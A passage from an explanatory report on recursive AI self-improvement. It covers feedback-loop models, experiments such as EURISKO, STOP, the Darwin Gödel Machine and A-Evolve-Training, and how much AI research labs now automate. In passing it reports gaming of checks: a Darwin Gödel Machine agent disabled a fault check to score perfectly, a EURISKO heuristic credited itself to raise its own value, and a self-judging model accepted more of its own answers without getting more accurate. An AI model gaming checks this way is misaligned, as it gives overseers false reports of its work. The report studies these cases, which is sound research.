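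Acceleration sustains itself if the product of these three quantities exceeds 1. If r is 1, tripling efficiency must improve the models enough to triple research effort. Since tripling efficiency adds about seven points, each point must raise research effort by roughly 15 per cent.

They roughly estimated the actual figure from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 alongside the company's first coding agent. At that time it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, so tripling efficiency would less than double research effort. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

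The authors think the fourfold figure is too high and that research as a whole speeds up less than the tasks engineers use AI for, so 9 per cent looks like an overestimate. But that figure is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last six points and none from the first ten, the recent figure would be 26 per cent per point. The authors expect the figure to rise and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

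The threshold is uncertain too. The table repeats their calculation with other estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining (the authors' choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
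| 10-fold | The whole development process | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, 9 per cent per point would already be enough. That combination is rough, because the authors estimated the link between efficiency and capability from training compute alone. Still, their conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on a quantity that other researchers have estimated very differently.

Even if the product exceeded 1, it might not stay above 1. Suppose that training a model consists of two 50-day jobs, and that AI can speed up only one of them. Making that job ten times faster cuts the total from 100 days to 55, but making it a thousand times faster still leaves just over 50. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall. The authors call this a growth spurt and think it is likely, because AI will probably help most with work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster.

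For the same reason, AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms without improving as much at other things. The result would be a seed AI with narrow talents, at least at first. There is also a financial loop, in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which help produce better models. This loop is slower because chips and data centres take time to build, but it could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone.

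### Delay, difficulty and shared progress

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number, like k in Fermi's reactor, to determine whether a small improvement in an AI's research ability leads to a larger or smaller improvement in the next development cycle. The number is gain × closure / hardening. Gain is how much the improvement could raise research productivity. Closure is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. Hardening is how much more difficult research becomes after each advance.

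Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 30 per cent, two-thirds of that gain reaches the next model, and further progress becomes 25 per cent harder. The ratio of the gain passed on to the added difficulty is 20/25, or 0.8, so the effect fades over successive cycles. If the laboratory gets better at testing AI-written ideas and 90 per cent of the gain survives, the ratio rises to 27/25, or 1.08, and the effect grows, even though the AI is no more intelligent than before. The ratio therefore doesn't have to pass 1 at any particular level of AI ability, and people may still be doing part of the work when it does.

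More money or staff would speed up progress in this model without changing the reproduction number. The delay before an improvement leads to better research doesn't change the number either, but it limits how fast the effect can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of an improvement takes at least about ten months to double, however much research the laboratory does, and halving the delay halves this minimum.

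Burtsev then simulated several levels of gain. On his scale of capability, present AI is at 0, AGI (broadly competent AI) at 0.5, much more capable superintelligence at 0.8, and the limit of present methods at 1. He set the speed of progress so that AGI would arrive in 24 years without feedback, roughly as expert surveys predict, and used a delay of six months.

| Gain | Years until AGI | Years until superintelligence | Years between them |
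|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Nobody has measured the gain, and Burtsev chose the values to show different kinds of behaviour, so these dates are not forecasts. With a gain of 0.5, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. With a gain of 3, the number rises slightly above 1, starting a self-amplifying period that ends before AGI arrives. In every case, research gets so hard near the limit that the number ends up below 1, though a scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start another self-amplifying period.

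Laboratories also learn from one another through publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Suppose that each improvement in one of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements in the same laboratory and 0.5 in the other. Neither laboratory's loop would sustain itself alone, but together the two have a reproduction number of 1.2. The AI industry could therefore amplify its own progress even if every laboratory had correctly concluded that its own loop was too weak.

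This makes an unnoticed crossing more plausible. Just above 1, growth is so slow that it looks like ordinary progress. A laboratory that has recently bought many more chips may improve much faster without any self-amplification, so people can't tell from a graph of test scores whether the improvement is self-amplifying.

### What data would decide

The three 2026 papers differ mainly on how much we can learn from measuring today's loop. Cunningham and colleagues say the product of their three links is arguably the most important quantity to estimate and track. Ord replies that any such measurement is only limited evidence for an explosion if it is above 1, or against one if it is below 1, because the returns may change later. Burtsev's simulations show how that could happen. Measuring the loop could show whether progress is sustaining itself now, but predicting how far it will go also requires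 knowing the limits ahead.

A laboratory could test how much scarce compute limits progress by giving some research teams twice as much AI labour, others twice as much compute, and others both. If doubling AI labour alone produced nearly as much progress as doubling both, scarce compute would not be much of an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this experiment would be expensive and suggest the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much progress they would expect in each case.

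A laboratory could measure how model capability affects research output by randomly assigning its researchers to an older or a newer model and comparing what they achieve. If the models were only one ECI point apart, it would be hard to tell a 9 per cent gain in output from a 15 per cent gain. A gap of seven points would make the test easier, because the laboratory would be distinguishing a near doubling of output from a near tripling. Laboratories would have to repeat the test with each generation of models, since the effect is probably changing.

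Estimates of r would improve if companies published the training compute of recent models and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Without knowing the starting share, outsiders can't tell whether the current share is large.

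Ord wants laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. If these times kept falling by a constant fraction, that would be a warning sign. If they stayed at several months, progress could still speed up, but only as much as each generation allowed. Applying Burtsev's model would also require figures for the share of AI-generated improvements that reach the next system and for how much laboratories gain from one another's work, which no company can measure alone.

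If the true value of r is close to 1, even good data may not show for years whether it is above or below 1. With b = 1 and a first doubling of six months, three doublings take 18.6 months if a is 0.95 and 17.4 months if a is 1.05, a difference of about five weeks. A million-fold gain would take 14 years in the first case and seven in the second, but nobody can yet measure software efficiency precisely enough to detect the five-week difference early on.

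## Experiments in which AI systems improve themselves or other AI systems

Since the late 1970s, researchers have built programs that change their own methods. More recent systems have rewritten the code around a language model, changed how another model trains, or attempted the research that leads to better models. Many made real gains, but no published experiment has shown improvement that continued without people. Usually the system was limited by something it could not change.

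### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, developed EURISKO in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The program worked with heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if an operation usually fails but is occasionally useful, look for a narrower version of it". It stored each heuristic as a record, with entries for when to use it, what to do and how valuable it had been. Because heuristics had the same format as everything else in the program, one heuristic could be applied to another. The rule above could find a heuristic that usually failed and produce a narrower one.

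EURISKO is best known for designing fleets for *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a game in which players design warships on a fixed budget and then fight one another. Lenat gave the program the rules. It designed fleets, ran simulated battles between them and changed the designs according to the results. Most entrants in the 1981 American championship brought a small number of large ships. Lenat brought 96 ships, most of them small and slow, and won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again with a new design. He stopped entering after the organisers said they would end the tournament if he won a third time.

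Lenat did much of the work himself. He read EURISKO's results in the mornings, removed bad heuristics and steered the search towards promising designs. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the 1981 win and EURISKO with about 40 per cent, and thought neither could have won alone.

The battle results were a clear measure of a fleet's quality but a poor measure of a heuristic's. One new heuristic rose to almost the highest possible value by adding its own name to the record of credit for each valuable discovery. Lenat and John Seely Brown later gave a more general reason why this line of work stalled. In Lenat's earlier program, which explored mathematics, concepts were very short pieces of code in a language close to mathematics, so a small random change often produced another meaningful concept. As the concepts grew more complicated, most changes produced nonsense. Lenat concluded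 that a program needed a great deal of ordinary knowledge before it could learn much by itself, and he spent the following decades entering it by hand in a project called Cyc.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Language models can propose changes to code that usually make sense, which removes much of Lenat's difficulty. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues used one in the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. It improves the program around a model, known as a scaffold or harness, which determines what to ask the model and what to do with the answers. STOP works as follows:

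1. The researchers write a short program called the improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest.
2. They score the improver itself by its average results on a set of small programming problems.
3. They run the improver on its own code, with that average as the score to raise.
4. The new improver then works on its own code, and so on.

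With GPT-4 as the language model, the improver's score rose over several rounds. The later versions used methods such as genetic algorithms, which combine parts of good answers to make new ones. Computer scientists had used these methods for decades, and GPT-4's training data presumably included descriptions of them. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the same loop made the improver worse. So whether the improver got better or worse depended on the quality of the language model, which the loop could not raise. Zelikman and colleagues did not claim full recursive self-improvement, because the model never changed.

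### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs of the original Gödel machine with tests. They started from a single coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could run commands and edit files. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
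2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature that would help.
3. The parent adds that feature to a copy of its own code, which makes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well on those.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The archive is there because some changes help only later. A new search tool might waste time at first but become very useful once another change lets the agent read long files.

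After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real faults from public software projects, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had gained better editing tools, ways of handling long texts, and a step in which the model reviews proposed solutions. Zhang and colleagues also ran one version in which the original agent made all the changes and another without the archive, and both did worse than the full system. In a separate trial, one agent got a perfect score by disabling the check for a fault instead of correcting the fault.

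Li, Li and Li (2026) consider this the most direct evidence so far of a system redesigning itself. Some of the gain was catching up, though, because Zhang and colleagues had deliberately made the first agent very simple. They also noted that the model had probably seen SWE-bench during training but was less likely to have seen Polyglot. The model's weights stayed fixed, as did the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The run ended after its 80 rounds, so it doesn't show when the gains would have stopped.

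Later systems removed some of these restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. If agent A scores 40 per cent and its descendants average 41, while agent B scores 35 and its descendants average 48, B is the better parent. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools during a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also modify the procedure they use to make modifications.

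Changes to a scaffold may soon stop helping when the model inside it is weak. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes thirteen rounds of changes around Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with four billion weights. The system proposed two changes per round and kept at most one. On 48 development tasks, with four attempts at each, the success rate rose from 15.6 per cent to 20.4, 22.1 and 22.5 in the first three rounds. With 192 attempts, chance alone typically moves such a score by about three percentage points, so the third round's gain of 0.4 points could easily be chance. Both proposals failed in rounds 4, 5 and 12, so the system kept ten changes in all. When the researchers removed components, they found that the result depended mainly on a file of lessons from earlier failures and three changes to the tools.

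### Improving how models train

A better scaffold gets more out of a model, but improving the model itself requires changing its training. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, contributed indirectly to changes in training. People give it a program and an automatic way of scoring it. DeepMind's Gemini language models then propose changes, and the system keeps the better programs and bases further proposals on them.

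One of these programs determined how to split up large matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic in a neural network, so that they run well on Google's chips. AlphaEvolve's version made the operation 23 per cent faster on average, which shortened the training of a Gemini model by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the operation took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have shortened training by only that much. Larger gains had to come from other parts of the code. This is a feedback loop, since Gemini models helped to train a later Gemini model, but DeepMind's researchers described the gains as moderate, and each cycle takes months.

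Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, gave AI agents control of a larger part of the process. The agents worked on post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Their task was to make a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights better at logic puzzles, for a public competition run by Nvidia. In each round, eight copies of the same agent worked separately:

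- One agent ran the standard training method without changes, to show how much results varied by chance.
- The other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as new training data, a different mixture of puzzle types or a new training schedule. They wrote the code, started the training runs and fixed whatever broke.
- Another agent summarised the results, and one more rewrote the research plan for the next round.

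People had prepared the starting model, the evaluation code and a set of ground rules that the planning agent could read but not change. The agents then worked without human help for several weeks. After four rounds, their model scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026.

The most interesting result came when the agents' score on an internal test diverged from their competition score. At first, a gain on one usually meant a gain on the other. Later the agents found changes that raised the internal score to a record 0.93 or 0.94, mainly by improving accuracy on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the competition score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The planning agent then rewrote the plan to look for changes that raised the competition score even if they lowered the internal one. Shi and colleagues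 describe this as discovery rather than optimisation. The correction was sensible, but people had made it much easier by stating in the ground rules that the competition score was authoritative and that a gap between the scores was a warning.

The agents also checked their competition score after every round, so they reached 0.86 partly by selecting for that score, and they might score lower on a fresh set of puzzles. The comparison with human competitors is still reasonably fair, because they could do the same.

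A-Evolve-Training shows that agents can carry out a long and expensive training project. It doesn't show recursion, because the improved model did none of the work. Every round started from the same model, and the agents that ran the experiments had a better plan in round four than in round one but were otherwise no better. Shi and colleagues also ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but had no human result for comparison.

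*EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent that trained a model with four billion weights for GPQA, a test of difficult science questions with four options each. The first version of the model scored zero on a sample of 20 questions because it had learned to copy the instructions instead of answering. After the agent corrected the format of the training data, the model scored 30 per cent on the full test. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so most of the rise from zero came from getting the model to answer at all.

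### AI systems as researchers

Anthropic tests its models on one part of AI research by giving them the code that trains a small language model and asking them to make it run as fast as possible. Its best model made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026.

That is a very large improvement in eleven months, and it is good evidence that the models have become much better at this sort of engineering. It doesn't show that they can make Anthropic's real training 52 times faster, because the test has plenty of inefficiency to remove, whereas engineers have spent years removing it from the code that trains large models. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent gain came from code that had already been through that work. The two results involve different models and tasks, but the gap between them illustrates how heavily a speed-up depends on the inefficiency left in the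 starting code.

Anthropic has also tried agents on an unsolved problem. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that the question was whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety if people one day have to supervise machines more capable than themselves. Researchers usually score this by training the strong model on the weak model's answers. If the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong model would get 80 per cent after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 75 per cent has recovered three-quarters of the difference.

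Anthropic's agents, which it calls automated alignment researchers, came close to solving a problem on which two human researchers made modest progress in about a week. The agents worked for a total of more than 800 hours, roughly ten times the 80 or so hours that two people would work in an ordinary week. That extra time is still an advantage, because a laboratory can start more agents far more easily than it can hire more researchers. But people had chosen the problem, and the agents could use a numerical score to check whether each idea had worked.

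Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens without such a number. They gave agents the main research questions of two good papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power for each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the agents' work.

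The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions themselves, and the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. But these authors knew the problems unusually well, whereas conference reviewers of AI-written papers often do not.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that he thought attempts to have AI models train new ones had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told the newspaper that AI companies are now much closer to such leaps.

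### The five-level scale

The September 2026 preprint with the five levels, "The Last AI Built by Humans", sorts systems by how many of the decisions an AI makes. It has thirty-five authors and has not been through peer review. The levels are as follows, with the example of a model that is bad at geometry:

1. AI carries out improvements that people designed. Engineers write a plan for extra geometry training, and the AI runs it.
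2. AI finds its weaknesses and chooses how to fix them. It notices the poor geometry scores and picks a training method.
3. AI decides what it needs to learn from next. It works out which kinds of geometry problem it has seen too rarely and writes or collects more of them.
4. AI continues to adapt after its release. It learns from the geometry questions that students ask it.
5. AI improves the method of improvement. It finds that its way of detecting weaknesses misses some of them, and replaces it.

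According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), the researchers sorted 491 earlier papers into these levels, putting 75.4 per cent at levels 1 and 2 and 5.9 per cent (29 papers) at level 5. At level 5, people can still set the goals, guard the tests and veto a release.

The table applies these definitions to the systems above. The authors of the scale may well have placed some of them differently.

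| System | What the AI decided | What people decided | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Which heuristics to change, including those that change heuristics | The subject, the score and which bad heuristics to remove | 5, with a lot of help |
| STOP | How its improver works | The model, the problems and the score | 5, for a very short program |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Which weakness in its own code to fix, and how | The model, the tests and the rules of the archive | 2, arguably 5 |
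| Hyperagents | The same, plus how to make modifications | The tasks and the score | 5 |
| AlphaEvolve | How to rewrite a given program | The program and the score | 1 |
| A-Evolve-Training | Training data, methods and the plan for each round | The starting model, the tests and the ground rules | 3, partly 5 |
| EvoMaster | Training data and format | The starting model and the test | 3 |
| Anthropic's training-code task | How to speed up given code | The code and the goal | 1 |
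| Automated alignment researchers | Which ideas to try | The problem and the score | 2, if the results go into a new model |
| Agents in Kirgis and colleagues' tests | How to investigate a question | The question | 2, if the results go into a new model |

The Darwin Gödel Machine is hard to classify because its agents use the same code to solve ordinary tasks and to modify themselves. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) offers a stricter test for the top level, which requires a system to change the improvement mechanism itself, such as the goal or the rule for selecting changes, and keep that change for later rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine would fail this test because its selection rules were fixed, while A-Evolve-Training would partly pass because its planning agent changed what counted as a good result.

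A high level doesn't mean that a system is powerful. By these definitions, a program from 1981 is at level 5, and AlphaEvolve, which sped up the training of one of the world's leading models, is at level 1. The scale also doesn't measure how well a system has been tested. For this reason, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) treats autonomy and strength of evidence separately, and reserves its own top grade for systems where a test has confirmed that the improver got better.

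### What a better score leaves open

Few studies include such a test. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Only 60 per cent reported results on tasks that had not been used to choose which changes to keep. Only 22 per cent ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results, so in most of the others the gain could have come from one lucky run.

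Twenty-six of the studies claimed that the system had become better at making improvements, which is the claim that matters most for a seed AI. A higher final score can't establish it, so Chen and colleagues recommend a "swap test". Suppose a self-modifying agent's score on its tasks has risen over 50 versions. A researcher gives version 1 and version 50 the same starting program and the same budget, and asks each to improve the program. If the program scores 30 per cent on a new set of tasks after version 1's changes and 36 per cent after version 50's, version 50 is the better improver. If it scores 30 per cent in both cases, the agent has become better at its tasks but not at making improvements. Only four of the 26 studies made such a comparison.

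The Darwin Gödel Machine outperformed a version in which the original agent made all the changes. This is weaker evidence because the later agents may have been better at modifying code, or the two runs may have ended up with different programs to modify, some of them easier to improve. To show that the gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over many generations and find that the advantage keeps growing.

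Careful controls can reduce the share of a gain that is credited to self-improvement. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write programs for a simulated two-armed robot, watch them run and repair them. They place this loop at the first three of the five levels because the model and its way of working never changed. The process produced seven programs that passed the final exam, covering four of the seven tasks, and five of those programs came from first drafts that needed no repair. No program passed in 18 attempts at the other three tasks.

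Bai and colleagues found that repairing an old program gave a better result than writing a new one in all eight of their controlled comparisons. But when they compared the repaired programs with the best of several independent attempts, repair won only five times out of eight. If the two methods were equally good, repair would do at least that well more than a third of the time. Most of the benefit of repair came from having the earlier program to start from, and feedback on its failures added a little more. A system that seems to learn from its mistakes may be gaining mainly from extra attempts and from keeping its best work.

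A self-improvement loop can keep passing its tests for a long time without getting better at the intended task. Chen and colleagues describe a model that judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to the robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task the skills were for.

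Nearly all of these experiments concern work that a computer can score quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds stronger evidence of self-improvement where there are stronger ways to check the results, and that people are still needed to choose a research direction. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) goes further and proposes as a law that self-improvement is possible only in fields where results can be checked. Part of this pattern reflects what researchers choose to study, because self-improvement loops are easier to build where results are easy to check. The absence of loops in other fields doesn't prove that they would fail there.

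Fast scoring also favours changes that help immediately. Shi and colleagues compare their work with Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent runs five-minute training experiments on a very small model. One machine can run 288 of these in a day, whereas A-Evolve-Training tried 32 candidates in several weeks, four of which were unchanged baselines. An agent with 288 tries a day can do well by trying almost anything and keeping what works. Short tasks therefore hardly test how well an agent chooses which ideas to try, a skill it needs when it has only seven tries in a round.

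Most of these runs were also too short to show open-ended self-improvement. A run that ends after four rounds, or 80, while changes are still available can't show whether the system would have found new ones once those ran out. The system built around the small Qwen model came closer to a real test, and it stopped improving. A stronger model might have found more changes, but it would have had to come from outside the loop.

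A direct test would let a model train its own successor. The experimenters would then have the original and the successor each train another model from the same starting point, compare the results, and repeat this for several generations without contributing any ideas. The test would be cheapest with very small models, where a failed attempt costs almost nothing. Shi and colleagues' experience suggests that success with small models might not carry over to larger ones. Their first design divided the work among specialised agents, like a human research team, and it failed on the 30-billion-weight model, where runs were too expensive to repeat often enough to separate a real gain from chance.

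## How much of AI research AI now does inside the laboratories

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, on a much larger scale than any published experiment. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The agents were doing ordinary work rather than taking part in a controlled test, and most of what outsiders know about such work comes from figures the companies chose to publish. AI clearly does a large and growing share of the work, but that doesn't show how much it speeds up the research.

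### Who writes the code

Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its working software in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic first released its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, counts lines that went into production and that the company could trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

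The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a fifth of that code wasn't Claude's, that fifth alone would be 1.6 times everything the engineer merged per day in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more than they used to, and one had written no code for about five months. Anthropic's tracing has gaps, and the remaining fifth includes files that other software generated, so Claude's share of the code that someone had to write may be well above 80 per cent.

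Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) quotes a later statement in which Google gave no percentage but said it used AI, to varying degrees, in almost all its coding, technical design and search for research ideas.

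The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much of the work it does. An engineer might spend two days deciding how a new training method should work, ask an agent to write it, and spend another day checking the resulting 1,000 lines. All 1,000 lines would count as the AI's work. Many lines are also of little use. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody much needs.

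### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI could automate it. The table applies the scale to an engineer whose training jobs keep crashing.

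| Level | What the AI does | The crashing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | The engineer finds the fault and fixes it. |
| AL1 and AL2 | Assists | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means. |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | Large parts of the task, under close direction | The engineer suggests possible causes, and the AI tests them and writes the fix. |
| AL4 ("leads") | Most of the task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | The engineer tells the AI that jobs are crashing. It finds the cause and proposes a fix. |
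| AL5 | Everything, with no person involved | The AI notices the crashes, decides to investigate, and installs a fix that it has tested. |

Anthropic describes a real case much like AL4. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes. It did this in about two hours, when the work would normally take two or three days.

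By August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and worked fully autonomously on none. Chan and colleagues describe the 26 per cent as work that AI "autonomously completed" under high-level supervision, which is a little stronger than Anthropic's definition, because an AI can lead a task and still need a person to finish it.

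The Chinese technology site IT之家 explained the rating method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then chose the rating.

A lenient judge could easily have put the figure too high. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of any standard method. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, leniency alone would not explain the rise since February. But the rise may exaggerate how much Claude's abilities changed. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have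 brought a large number of them up to that level within a few months.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own assessment, it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the year before. OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

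OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If three agents each spend a workday trying to fix the same fault and only one succeeds, that still counts as three workdays.

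Over the previous six months, people had stepped in to help the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This help may have ranged from a single sentence to rescuing a failing task. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of it, while writing code, technical help and monitoring training runs had all grown.

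An AI classifier estimated that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, counting only tasks whose outcome it could establish. But the technology writer Ramez Naam, in a September 2026 essay, "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Flat results would be strong evidence against rapid improvement if the tasks stayed the same, but OpenAI says its researchers gave the agents harder work as they got better, which would make the evidence weaker.

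The figures from different companies can't be compared because they measure different things. In the same month, a single team could have AI write 80 per cent of its code, lead 26 per cent of its tasks and run for three workdays per human workday. Companies also define their goal of recursive self-improvement differently. The Los Angeles Times reports that some use the term for any contribution by AI to better models, while others reserve it for fully autonomous work.

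### Why most of the work is not most of the time

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent writing code, running tests and fixing bugs, and 20 spent by people choosing what to try and judging the results. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, it takes eight days instead of 80. The whole project then takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast, and the share of that time taken by people's work rises from a fifth to more than two-thirds.

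According to Amdahl's law in computer science, if AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k) times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share becomes ten times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

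Speeding up a quarter of the work makes little difference to the overall pace, however fast the AI is. The last few per cent matter most, because increasing the share of work that AI speeds up from 90 to 99 per cent raises the maximum overall speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its research with only a moderate effect on its pace, and then speed up a great deal when AI took over the remaining tasks.

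Code review has already become one such limit at Anthropic. Its engineers now produce so much code that the company has an AI reviewer check every proposed change. After testing this reviewer on past changes, Anthropic estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website, leaving people to find the rest.

Some of what AI does is also work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have had an engineer work on these errors for that long, so Claude didn't bring the next model forward by anywhere near four years.

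Computing power is another limit. In August, OpenAI restricted the use of its newest model, Astra, for security reasons, and the computing power that researchers used for training experiments on it fell by 59 per cent in a week. They moved to other models so quickly that their total use of computing power hardly changed, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips. Training runs also take time. According to Chan and colleagues, they can last three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten them.

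### From productive staff to faster progress

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR warned that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at estimating their effect.

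Even a true fourfold gain for each researcher would not make progress four times as fast. Anthropic estimated that the help AI gave its staff would have to grow roughly tenfold for overall progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this estimate is far too pessimistic. Its author guessed that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and understood a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to imply that they would need to work about eight times as fast.

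Under all three of these guesses, a fourfold gain in researchers' speed would less than double the rate of progress, assuming that progress rises as a fixed power of that speed. If progress doubles when researchers work N times as fast, the power is log 2 / log N. With N = 5, the power is 0.43, and progress would be 4^0.43, or 1.8, times as fast. With N = 8, it would be 1.6 times as fast, and with Anthropic's figure of about 40, 1.3 times.

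### Has progress sped up?

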